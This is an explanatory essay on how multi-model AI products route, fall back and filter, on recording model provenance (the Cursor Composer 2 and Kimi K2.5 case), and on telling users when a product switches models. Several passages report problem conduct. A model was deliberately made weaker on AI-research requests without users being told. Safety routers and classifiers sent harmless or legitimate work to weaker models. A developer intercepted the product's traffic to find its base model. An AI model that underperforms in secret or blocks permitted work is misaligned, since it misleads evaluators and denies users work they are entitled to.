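# Multi-model AI products: what a responsible pipeline should document and disclose

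## What is a multi-model AI product, and who answers for it?

A multi-model AI product uses two or more AI models to produce, check or filter an answer. The user sends one request and reads one reply, but one model may choose where the request goes, another may write the text and a third may check it. Engineers often call such products compound AI systems, and as of 2026 they are common in business software. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad and Arora, 2026) reports that a single request to Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can set off three to five model calls.

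Cost is a major reason products use more than one model. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic tested eight models on 100 school-level mathematics problems. A small local model solved 78% of them, while the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times as much per question. A company with similar requests would overpay for most of them if it always used an expensive model, but would get about a fifth wrong if it used only the small one.

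### How the models fit together

The company that builds a product out of models is its operator, and it has several ways to join them up.

A *router* reads a request before any model answers it and sends it to one model. Since May 2026, the Auto setting in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, has routed requests by type of task (GitHub, *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code*, 2026). The setting chooses a model based on how hard the task looks and which models are working normally at that moment. Programmers can hover over a reply to see which model wrote it.

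In a *cascade*, a request goes to a cheap model first and to an expensive one only if the first result looks doubtful. Snowflake, a data company, uses a cascade to filter database rows by meaning, for example to find the reviews that are complaints. A small Llama model gives every row a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts rows with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the uncertain ones to a Llama model about nine times the size. *Cortex AISQL* (2025) reports that across six public datasets this cut the average running time from 976 seconds to 336, while F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.812 to 0.777. The small model alone scored 0.659. In *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL*, Liskowski and Schmaus (2026) attribute all of a cascade's errors to the rows that the small model decided alone, but this is partly by definition, because they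 treat the large model's answers as correct.

A router chooses a model before any model runs, so it runs only one but sometimes picks the wrong one. A cascade checks the first model's output before deciding whether to run another, so it sometimes runs two.

A *fallback* is a model or host that takes over when the intended one is unavailable, overloaded or blocked. In Anthropic's assistant, Claude, some requests that trigger a safety check go to a less capable model. The user then sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Companies that use the same models through Anthropic's API must turn on the fallback themselves, and it covers only refusals. If the model is overloaded, they get an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and need their own substitute.

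Microsoft's Researcher, an agent that writes reports from the web and a company's own files, can use two models as *drafter and checker*. A GPT model from OpenAI writes the report, and Claude reviews and improves it if the customer's administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. Researcher can also run the two models *in parallel*, keep both reports and add a summary of where they agree and differ, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*.

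Last, a *safety filter* checks the request, the answer or both, and blocks anything that breaks the rules. Snowflake's Cortex Guard, built with Meta's Llama Guard 3, checks an answer before the customer's application receives it. These filters are models too, so each one adds another model that can make mistakes.

### One letter through the pipeline

Real products combine these arrangements. Suppose an insurer sends 10,000 claims letters a month. A claims handler enters the decision and the reasons, and a letter service drafts the text. The service uses a small model for 8,000 of the letters, a large model for 1,800 and a fallback model for 200.

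In one of those 200, a policyholder's kitchen has flooded, and the handler has decided that the insurer will pay for the floor but not the cupboards, because the policy excludes damage from slow leaks.

1. The router, a small trained model, reads the handler's notes. A part payment with an exclusion clause looks difficult, so it picks the large model.
2. The company that runs the large model is overloaded and returns an error.
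3. The service sends the same notes to the fallback model, which comes from another developer and runs on another company's machines. This model drafts the letter.
4. A checking model compares the draft with the claim file, finds that the draft cites the wrong clause of the policy, and corrects it.
5. A safety filter screens the letter for abusive language and for other customers' personal data.
6. The letter appears on the handler's screen under the insurer's letterhead.

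Four models ran, but not the one the router chose. Neither the handler nor the policyholder can tell this from the page. Two per cent comes to 2,400 letters a year, and in this example they are disproportionately the hard ones, because the router would have sent a simple letter to the small model, which was working.

### Who can see what

Several parties helped produce that letter. A developer trained each model, and a host ran it and sold access to it. The insurer is the operator, its claims handlers are the users, and the policyholder is the person affected. A smaller insurer that licensed the letter service for its own staff would be a business customer. One organisation often fills several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which does research, supplies models and runs a chatbot.

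| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model | What the operator built around the model |
| Host | The requests it receives, its own hardware and settings | The other models in the pipeline, what becomes of the answer |
| Operator | Its own router, instructions and logs, and whatever the host reports | The training, and changes that the host keeps to itself |
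| Business customer | The contract, the settings it controls, the operator's reports | The path of a single answer, unless the operator shares it |
| User | The answer and any label on the screen | Which models drafted, checked or failed |
| Person affected | The letter | Whether any model took part |

No row of the table covers the whole chain. Neumann and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that typically nobody can observe all the components and how they interact. Public bodies have this problem too. The French government runs compar:IA, a site where people compare the answers of different models. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that the site's team cannot verify whether a closed model's reply comes from that model alone or also from routing, tools or extra processing. Outsiders also cannot reconstruct the chain from what companies publish.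 Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but they describe the result as incomplete because public documents leave out private deals.

All this makes it hard to settle who should answer for a bad letter. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the legally responsible organisation may not know about a risk. A supplier may have kept quiet about it, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may come from how the parts interact and appear only when somebody uses the whole product.

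The third reason is the most awkward, because no supplier can warn of it. Neumann and Singh illustrate it with a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service then classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and another model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company receives a formal report on an employee who only had a stressful afternoon. Testing the language model alone would not have caught this, and testing the finished chatbot might have caught the outcome without showing which step caused it.

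*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the regulated organisation primarily responsible, while giving more weight to how developers and integrators shape the risk. That seems right for the letter service, because the insurer chose and combined the models and is the only party in the chain that the policyholder deals with. (EU law assigns duties by its own roles, "provider" and "deployer".) But the insurer can answer only for what it can find out, so it depends heavily on the information it gets from developers and hosts before something goes wrong.

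### Why a document about one model is not enough

Developers most often give operators a model card, which describes a trained model's intended uses, test results and known limits. The quality varies a good deal. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone, and observed that developers rarely update the documents when the models change.

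Better model cards would help, but even an excellent card describes only one component of a product, and the model name on it can stand for different things on different days. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, lists many of the things that can vary under one name. The name may be an alias, whose underlying version changes, or a snapshot, which stays fixed. The model may or may not have searched the web before it answered. It may have run with high or low "effort", a setting for how much computation goes into the reply. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that Anthropic lowered the default effort in its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026, and users complained of worse results although the model itself had not changed.

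The choice of host also affects the product. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured openly available models that many companies host, and found that the same model differed between hosts in speed, error handling and how much text it could take in. For DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts raised the average output speed by about 90% over the developer's own service. They did not test whether the answers were equally good. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) comes closer to that question, reporting that changing only the software that runs a model often moved its benchmark accuracy by more than several percentage points. In many cases the share of individual answers that changed was larger than the change in accuracy, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. An operator that watches only the average would miss these changes, even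 though they could affect the letter a policyholder receives.

A practical worry for the insurer is how much text each model can take in. Microsoft, which sells operators a ready-made router, advises them to design for the smallest limit among the models in the pool. If the insurer's large model can read a whole claim file but its fallback model can read only half, the service may draft a letter without an important page when heavy demand sends the claim to the fallback. The two model cards wouldn't reveal this problem, even if both were accurate.

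One remedy is a system card, which covers the product as a whole. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that the risk lies more in the system than in any single model. Mamirov and colleagues are less hopeful because many existing system cards are too general to act on. A system card also describes how the pipeline should work, but it cannot show which path the letter about the kitchen took, so the operator needs a record of that individual answer.

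### Documenting, disclosing and giving access

People who call for "transparency" in such products tend to conflate three practices with different audiences. An operator documents when it keeps records for its own use, discloses when it gives information to users and customers, and gives access when it lets auditors or regulators inspect unpublished records.

For the kitchen letter, the insurer would document the router's choice, the error, the name, version and host of the fallback model, and the checker's correction. On the handler's screen, it might disclose a single line saying that a substitute model drafted the letter. A regulator investigating a complaint would get access to the full record. Schmalbach proposes a similar division into a public tier of short labels, an operational tier for people who debug and administer the product, and an audit tier with the most complete record.

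An operator can document its pipeline without disclosing anything, or disclose without documenting. It can keep detailed logs and tell users nothing. It can also print "powered by" and a model's name on every page without keeping a record to support the claim, which is arguably worse because nobody can check it afterwards. Microsoft's router returns the name of the chosen model with every answer, and Microsoft urges operators to log it. An operator that ignores this advice has received a disclosure but documented nothing. Snowflake reports after each query what share of the rows went to the large model. A customer can use that figure to adjust the budget, but not to find a row that the small model got wrong.

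Operators have reasons to withhold some details. Publishing a safety threshold helps people who want to get around it, and contracts may forbid naming a supplier. Schmalbach accepts this but asks that the record mark every withheld item and give the reason. The insurer could then show its claims handlers "host withheld under contract" in place of the host's name, and a regulator with access would know there is a name to ask for.

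## What should a product say about where its models come from?

The insurer must know who hosts a model before it can write "host withheld under contract" on a record. The same is true of the model's developer, its base model (the existing model from which the developer made it), its version and its licence. Some operators know all this but publish little of it. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, was a well-documented example in March 2026.

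### What happened with Composer 2

Cursor offers other developers' models in its editor and also trains its own, including Composer 2, released on 19 March. *Introducing Composer 2* described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credited the gains over earlier versions to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and continued pretraining gives an existing model more of it. A specialist could therefore have guessed that Cursor had started from an existing model, but the post did not name one. Its results table compared Composer 2 with Composer 1.5 (61.3 to 44.2 on Cursor's own benchmark) but gave no score for the base model, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from Cursor's training and how much from a better starting point.

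A developer who posts as Fynn found the base model within hours. Cursor lets users change the web address where the editor sends requests for OpenAI's models. According to VentureBeat, Fynn changed it to a debugging server and read what arrived. The request contained the model identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, and Kimi K2.5 is an open model that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released in January 2026. "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the better attempts. Fynn noted that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

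An identifier is weak evidence on its own, because the operator chooses it and can change it. (Fynn advised Cursor to "at least rename the model ID".) The companies' own statements confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. On 20 March, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base" (post reproduced in Çelebi, 2026, *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5*). Robinson did not name the base, but Moonshot posted that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (full text in Willison, 2026). Fireworks AI also names Kimi as the base on its site. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger conceded, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog".

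Cursor's silence about its base models looks habitual, even if the word "miss" suggests an oversight. Willison (2025) noted in *Composer* that when Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025, one of the company's researchers avoided saying whether the model had an open base. A copy of the Composer 2 announcement from 6 April 2026, more than two weeks after Sanger's admission, still does not name Kimi, though it links to a technical report that does. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor's valuation as a research company and the sensitivity of a Chinese base model were possible motives, but these are inferences.

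Robinson also wrote that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model "came from the base". If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had. Neither the announcement nor Rush's later summary in *A technical report on Composer 2* gives a breakdown, so the figure depends on Robinson's statement alone. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead reports a quarter of the *pretraining*, which is a different quantity.

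Even if the figure is right, a model's share of the compute is a poor guide to how much of the finished product's knowledge, or how many of its faults, came from the base. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute just to produce the attempts it then scores.

Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use, but Willison quotes an added condition. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface. The condition also covers derivative works, so it still applies after further training. Çelebi wrote that Cursor's revenue was reportedly more than $2 billion a year, about eight times the threshold. Under the public licence alone, Cursor therefore had to display the name in its product, and mentioning it in a blog post would not have met the condition.

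But Cursor obtained the model through Fireworks, and a commercial agreement can replace public terms. Robinson said that Cursor was following the licence. VentureBeat thought that Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first, but outsiders can't tell whether it complied without seeing the contract. Moonshot's own staff may not have known either. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, a post on the personal blog deepakness, says that some of them publicly questioned Cursor's use of the model and then deleted their posts.

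Two months later, Cursor did what Sanger had promised. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states in one sentence that the new model uses the same open-source checkpoint (a saved state of a model) as Composer 2, "Moonshot's Kimi K2.5". The standard version cost the same as before.

### What a provenance record should hold

That sentence would satisfy most users, but a business customer that has to approve the product needs more information. The Composer case gives a fair idea of what that information is.

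The record should name the developer and the base model separately, and trace the chain of base models as far back as possible. Cursor developed Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The chain can't be traced further because the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* lists that model's own base as "undefined". The record should also at least outline later training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra pretraining on data that is mostly code, a short round of training on selected coding tasks, and then reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions.

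*Version* and *licence* should be recorded together, because terms change from one version to the next. The Kimi K2 licence requires large products to display "Kimi K2", the K2.5 licence requires "Kimi K2.5", and Moonshot changed the terms again with Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A host may also add its own terms. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K2.5 lists trial terms for the service, an NVIDIA licence for the model and, as additional information, Moonshot's modified licence, all of which an operator needs for a complete record.

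Customers worried about where their code goes need to know the *host* and the *country of processing*. The developer matters more if they are worried about how the model was trained. For example, Moonshot is a Chinese developer, but Fireworks is an American host, and running an open model on Fireworks' machines does not in itself send anything to Moonshot. News coverage of Composer 2 often treated these concerns as one.

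*Known limits* should cover what the operator has found in its own tests as well as what the developer admits. The last item is the *date* on which somebody checked the record, which matters because a supplier's page can disappear. In July 2026 Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 2, less than four months after launch, as Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded. A customer that had saved only a link would have had to reconstruct the entry. In August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it, so the "developer" entry also needed a new date.

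Here is such a record for the insurer's small model. Like the insurer, the names and figures are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name in the product | claims-letter-small, version 3 |
| Developer | The insurer's data team |
| Base model | Tarn 8B, version 1.2, from Tarn Labs; Tarn Labs does not say whether it started from another model |
| Later training | August 2026, on 40,000 past claims letters with customers' names removed |
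| Licence | Tarn Community Licence 1.2; commercial use allowed; credit required in product documentation |
| Host | The insurer's cloud supplier, on rented machines |
| Country of processing | Ireland; Germany if the Irish site fails |
| Known limits | English only; weak on part payments that involve more than one exclusion; reads about 20 pages of notes |
| Not known | What text Tarn Labs used for training |
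| Last checked | 1 December 2026, by the claims systems manager |

People leave out the "not known" row, but it may be the most useful one, because without it the next reader could assume that somebody checked and found no problems. The insurer could give nearly all of this to a business customer. A claims handler needs only the model's name and known limits, because those affect how closely to read a draft.

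### Inventories that software can read

A table works for one model, but a company with forty needs a list that its software can search. Software firms already list the components of their programs in software bills of materials. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, the firm can look up which programs contain it. The two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models as well.

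SPDX 3, which the Linux Foundation published in 2024, has an AI profile with fields for the type of model, its training, its test results, its limitations and any use of sensitive personal data. Typed links between entries record much of the provenance, with one type connecting a model to its ancestor and another connecting it to its training data. SPDX also separates the licence that a supplier *declared* from the licence that the record's writer *concluded* applies. For Composer 2, a customer might have entered Moonshot's modified licence as the declared licence and "commercial agreement through Fireworks, terms not seen" as the concluded one.

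CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023. An entry can contain a whole model card and a pedigree that lists the models it was derived from. The format also describes outside services, including who provides them and what data flows in and out, which suits a model that the operator rents without having a copy. Country of processing fits less neatly into either format, because both began as lists of software that a customer installs. An operator may have to add the country as a custom entry.

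If an inventory lists no ancestor for a model, readers can't tell whether the developer trained it from scratch, the developer didn't disclose the ancestor, or the person filling in the form never asked. SPDX lets the writer mark a set of links as complete or incomplete, or make no assertion about its completeness. Operators should use that option.

Neither format provides a way to detect a false entry. Cursor could have issued a CycloneDX file for Composer 2 with an empty pedigree, and the file would have passed every automatic check of its structure.

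### What a signature on a model proves

Signing a model solves part of this problem. The developer first runs each of the model's files through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. The developer then signs a list of the fingerprints with a private key. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the fingerprints again and use the matching public key to check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for this, Model Signing, in 2025.

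If the check succeeds, the insurer knows that nobody has altered its copy of Tarn 8B since Tarn Labs signed it. The check cannot show whether the model is any good, whether its training data was lawful, or whether Tarn Labs started from somebody else's model.

The protection also ends when the insurer trains the model further. Training changes the numbers in the files, so Tarn Labs' signature no longer matches. The insurer can sign the new files and attach a signed statement that they descend from Tarn 8B, but readers have to trust that statement because they can't confirm it by comparing the old and new fingerprints. Similarly, Cursor's signature on Composer 2 would have proved that the model came from Cursor, but not which model it was built from.

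The insurer rents the large model, so it has no files to check. A host can show a signed file but run a different one, and detecting this requires testing the model's answers.

### How complete is the information operators receive?

An operator fills in most of its record from what suppliers publish, so the record can be only as good as those documents. Mamirov and colleagues found little consistency among model cards. They also scored 50 models on how much their public documents covered. A few of the largest developers reached about 80%, while most fell below 60%. The biggest gaps were in safety topics such as deception and made-up answers. Language models did the scoring based on whether information was present, so a developer could score well even if its documents were inaccurate.

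Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power among the weakest areas. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, so it may overstate how much individual developers changed. An average of 40 still means that operators lack a lot of information about the models they use.

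Open models are not necessarily better documented. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 (the numbers that make up the model), but the European Open Source AI Index found no training code. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data Cursor used as undisclosed. Cursor's customers therefore lack information about both stages of training, even though the two companies now openly name each other.

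Asking companies which models they use does not guarantee a useful answer. Slack, the workplace chat service, has a form for apps in its directory that covers the models used, how long they retain data, and who hosts the app and where. Cursor's entry from February 2026 listed its models as "OpenAI, Anthropic, XAI, Gemini, Cursor". Most of these are companies rather than models, and the entry gives no version numbers and does not name the model that Cursor's own was built on.

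### Is there a good case for silence?

The usual arguments for disclosure are practical. If a supplier breaks a licence, the customer's product may change or disappear at short notice. Security staff need to know which published vulnerabilities apply to a model, and privacy staff need to know where it runs. VentureBeat urged companies that buy AI tools to ask their vendors about all three issues.

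The most important reason for a product with several models to record each model's base is that models can inherit flaws from it. Suppose researchers discover that Tarn 8B often confuses the date of a loss with the date of a claim. If the insurer has recorded the base model, it can see at once that this may affect 8,000 letters a month. If the fallback model, which another company sells under another name, also descends from Tarn 8B, another 200 letters may be affected. Worse, the fallback may make the same mistake as the model it is meant to be independent of. Nobody at the insurer would think to check for this unless both models' records named Tarn 8B as the base.

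Some companies object that the base model is a trade secret. Composer 2 is a poor example for them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the formula Cursor used to discourage needlessly long work, the kind of chips it trained on and several training choices that had not helped. A competitor would learn far more from these details than from the name of the base model, Kimi K2.5. The argument is stronger for training data, which is expensive to collect and easy to imitate once described. A general description, such as "past claims letters, names removed", usually gives customers what they need without revealing the data itself.

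Naming the base model does help attackers, who can download the same open model and practice attacks on it. But Fynn needed only hours to find Composer 2's base, and withholding the name won't secure a product whose security depends on nobody reading its traffic.

Cursor's own research suggests that the base model still matters after extensive further training, although others think that *later training makes the base irrelevant*. Robinson came close to that view in explaining that Composer 2's test results were "very different" from Kimi's because most of the compute was Cursor's. After that much training, Kimi K2.5's test results are indeed a bad guide to how well Composer 2 writes code. But Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, among other things. Its researchers also gave copies of a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small, medium or large amount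 of extra pretraining, then put every copy through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code beforehand earned higher rewards afterwards. This is only indirect evidence about flaws, because the experiment varied the pretraining rather than the base model, and it measured ability. But if what a model knows before reinforcement learning carries through to the end, some of its weaknesses probably do too.

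The objection from small firms deserves more sympathy. A company of five people that rents a model may have no way to learn which base model it was built on, and no lawyer to read three layers of terms. Keeping the record accurate is harder than writing it, because suppliers change models under the same name and every large customer sends its own questionnaire. A published mistake could also bring a legal claim that the firm would have avoided by publishing nothing.

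Letting a small firm write "supplier does not say" would remove some of this burden. The insurer's record has ten rows, and a small firm could fill in most of a similar one from its supplier's website and its own invoices. Slack's form shows that the basic questions fit into an ordinary app listing. Licences can also make allowances for size, as Moonshot's does by requiring only very large products to display the name. The developer or host could do most of the remaining work once for everybody by publishing a dated, machine-readable record that its customers pass on. A small firm should have to answer for its own training, its own choice of host and the accuracy of what it copied, but it shouldn't have to investigate a developer such as Moonshot.

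## Should users be told when a product switches models?

An operator can keep an accurate record of every model in its product and still switch a user to another model without telling them. OpenAI did this several times between August 2025 and February 2026. Users noticed and protested, and the company mostly responded by telling them more or by switching less.

### The ChatGPT and Codex episodes

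Before August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers chose a model from a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 came with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, for each request. Many users thought GPT-5 was a single model, Goldman reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025). Subscribers could still select GPT-5 Thinking by name, but OpenAI removed the older models from the menu without warning.

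Some users complained of broken workflows, and others missed GPT-4o's personality. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* also describes a suspicion that the router was sending everything to cheaper models. Within days, Altman brought back GPT-4o and promised that ChatGPT would display the model in use. According to The Decoder, users could then see the model's name by hovering over the Regenerate button.

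In September OpenAI began testing a second router, this one for safety. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could send a single message to a stricter model, then return to the model the user had chosen. As complaints spread, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) and added that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". This disclosure is weak because the routing worked message by message. If a user asked which model had written the previous answer, ChatGPT might correctly name the model handling the new message, which could be a different one.

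The safety router also switched models for people who were in no distress. The Decoder described a user's tests in which harmless personal messages and questions about ChatGPT's persona went to the stricter model. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that subscribers could not turn the switching off, and one of them called the model menu "basically UI theater". In October, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company improved its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and began sending the sensitive messages there instead, but users still had to ask which model was answering.

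OpenAI withdrew the original router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, in an update dated 11 December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). These users then got the fast model unless they selected a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures Altman published soon after the launch, which show that with the router, the use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. On average, the router had moved people to stronger models, although a subscriber who had used a reasoning model for everything may still have lost out.

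The stronger models were expensive to run and could take minutes to answer, and a source told WIRED that the delays had reduced the number of daily users. OpenAI said the reason for the withdrawal was that these users preferred the ordinary chat. The withdrawal also ended the rerouting of messages that showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by citing the new fast model's better scores on safety benchmarks.

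The next dispute concerned Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated classifiers sent traffic they flagged as suspicious to an older model, GPT-5.2. On 12 February a subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on its logs and found GPT-5.2 named in them. According to the subscriber's post, *Ask HN* (2026), the rerouting later resumed even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI.

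OpenAI acknowledges in *Cyber Safety* that the classifiers may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. At the time, only a test version of the command-line tool showed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add one to every version of Codex within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted a plan to include a link to the identity check in the notice. The link would be useful because it would show people how to get their model back.

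### What users see now

ChatGPT's users now mostly decide how much computation a question gets. In mid-2026 OpenAI let them turn automatic switching between the fast and reasoning models on or off. By October the fast setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switched automatically to a higher setting for hard questions. Business customers can still use a setting called "Higher intelligence" to have ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

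ChatGPT still switches models automatically when users reach a usage limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance moves to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows when the allowance will reset, if known, but doesn't say whether each answer is labeled with the substitute model's name. The October version of the page also included the sentence "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety". OpenAI had removed it by November without announcing that the switching had stopped, so readers can't tell whether a sensitive message still triggers a switch.

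According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude tells users when a safety check switches their conversation to another model, and users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. The checks also cover files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier conversations, so text the user never typed can cause a switch.

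When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models and did not tell the people who sent them. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations, since anyone measuring the model would mistake the weakened answers for its real ability. Anthropic soon apologised and moved these requests to the visible fallback it already used for cybersecurity and biology, according to Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

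GitHub Copilot shows which model wrote a reply. In July 2026, when a supplier was returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex, GitHub also relied on its public status page, which informs only the programmers who look at it. In *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026), GitHub told users that it was rerouting traffic automatically and that they should pick another model for the time being. The updates did not specify whether the traffic went to a different model or to a different host of the same one.

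### Four ways to handle a switch

These products use four designs, sometimes side by side.

| Design | What the user learns | What it costs | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent switch | Nothing, unless the answers feel different | Trust, if users find out; time lost looking for the cause of odd results | People who never chose a model and get equally good answers from the substitute |
| Notice after the fact | Which model answered | Space on the screen; a second attempt if the user rejects the answer | People who read an answer before acting on it |
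| Notice with a choice | That the chosen model is unavailable or delayed, and what the options are | A pause, and a decision the user may not be equipped to make | Experts, and anyone whose work can wait |
| Explicit error | That the chosen model did not answer | No answer until somebody acts | Companies whose software calls a model; data that must stay in one country |

A *silent switch* is the cheapest to build, but it can make a fault very hard to trace. In *GPT-5.2 doesn't work with the Response API*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described a program that extracts data from PDF files. A test on one file normally produced about one error in 300 runs. One day it produced 11, and for a short time OpenAI's site showed a message that it was using a default model in place of GPT-5.2. Chance alone would almost never produce a jump that large, but the developer couldn't establish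 whether a switch had caused it. (A reseller that secretly serves a cheaper model than the one it bills for is a separate problem, because nobody could trust its notices anyway.)

*Notice after the fact* works only if the user sees it in time. After a fallback, Claude stays on the less capable model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so someone who misses the notice may use the weaker model for hours because of one flagged message. A label on every answer gives the user more than one chance to notice the switch.

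OpenAI has used *notice with a choice* for both usage limits and safety. From November 2025, Codex offered users a smaller model once they had used 90% of their five-hour allowance, so they could save the remaining 10% for the hardest work. For some cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI now warns that an extra safety check may take time and offers a retry with a faster, less capable model. It promises not to "silently switch models through this control". Claude's off switch lets users decide once, in the settings. They aren't asked each time, but they have to decide before they know which requests the setting will affect.

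An *explicit error* gives software a clear signal to act on. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", that OpenAI's API returns when it blocks suspicious traffic. For some customers the error can arrive partway through an answer, so a program that displays text as it comes in needs a way to remove what it has already shown. For a refusal, Anthropic's API instead returns a normal success code and puts the reason for stopping inside the response, so a program that checks only the code would treat the refusal as a finished answer.

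An error can also affect people other than the person who caused it. If an organisation does not attach a separate identifier to each end user's requests, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. If a letter service omitted those identifiers, one person's suspicious requests could stop the service for all its users.

### Why the reason for the switch matters

Products switch models to save money, cope with a capacity shortage, prevent misuse or keep data in a particular place, and the same notice does not suit all four cases.

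When an operator switches models to save money, it gains and the user may lose. Platformer expects platforms to push people towards the cheapest option whenever they can. Altman's figures suggest that the GPT-5 router did the reverse on average, but users had no way of knowing this in the router's first days. An operator that routes by cost should at least name the model on each answer and describe the practice before people sign up. It doesn't need to interrupt anyone, since people who choose an "Auto" setting have already agreed to let the product pick.

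Capacity shortages are usually temporary, so a user might prefer to wait. A good notice includes the expected delay or the time when the user's allowance resets. The substitute may be a model the user could not have selected. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini, which was not on paying users' model menu, the fallback for those who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Sometimes the operator can remove the switch, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it stopped moving Plus and Pro subscribers to a smaller voice model after they reached their daily limit.

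An operator can't let users freely overrule a safety switch, or the safeguard would be pointless, but it can still tell them that the switch happened. This matters because many of the affected users have done nothing wrong. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that even people doing routine cybersecurity work should expect frequent fallbacks. Affected users need a way to appeal or verify their identity, as well as a notice.

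*Location of data* calls for the strictest treatment. A model available in a country does not necessarily run there. In October 2026, for example, people in the United Arab Emirates could use GPT-5.6, but OpenAI did not support it for customers who had asked for processing to stay in the country. A fallback that ignores such a setting sends the data abroad before anyone reads a notice, so the notice comes too late to prevent the transfer. The product should return an error unless it has a substitute that meets the same requirement.

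### The case for telling people, and the case for restraint

Consent is the most obvious reason to tell users about a switch. Someone who selects GPT-4o from a menu and gets another model has not received what they selected. Platformer advises AI companies to give users control and, where they can't, to be transparent instead.

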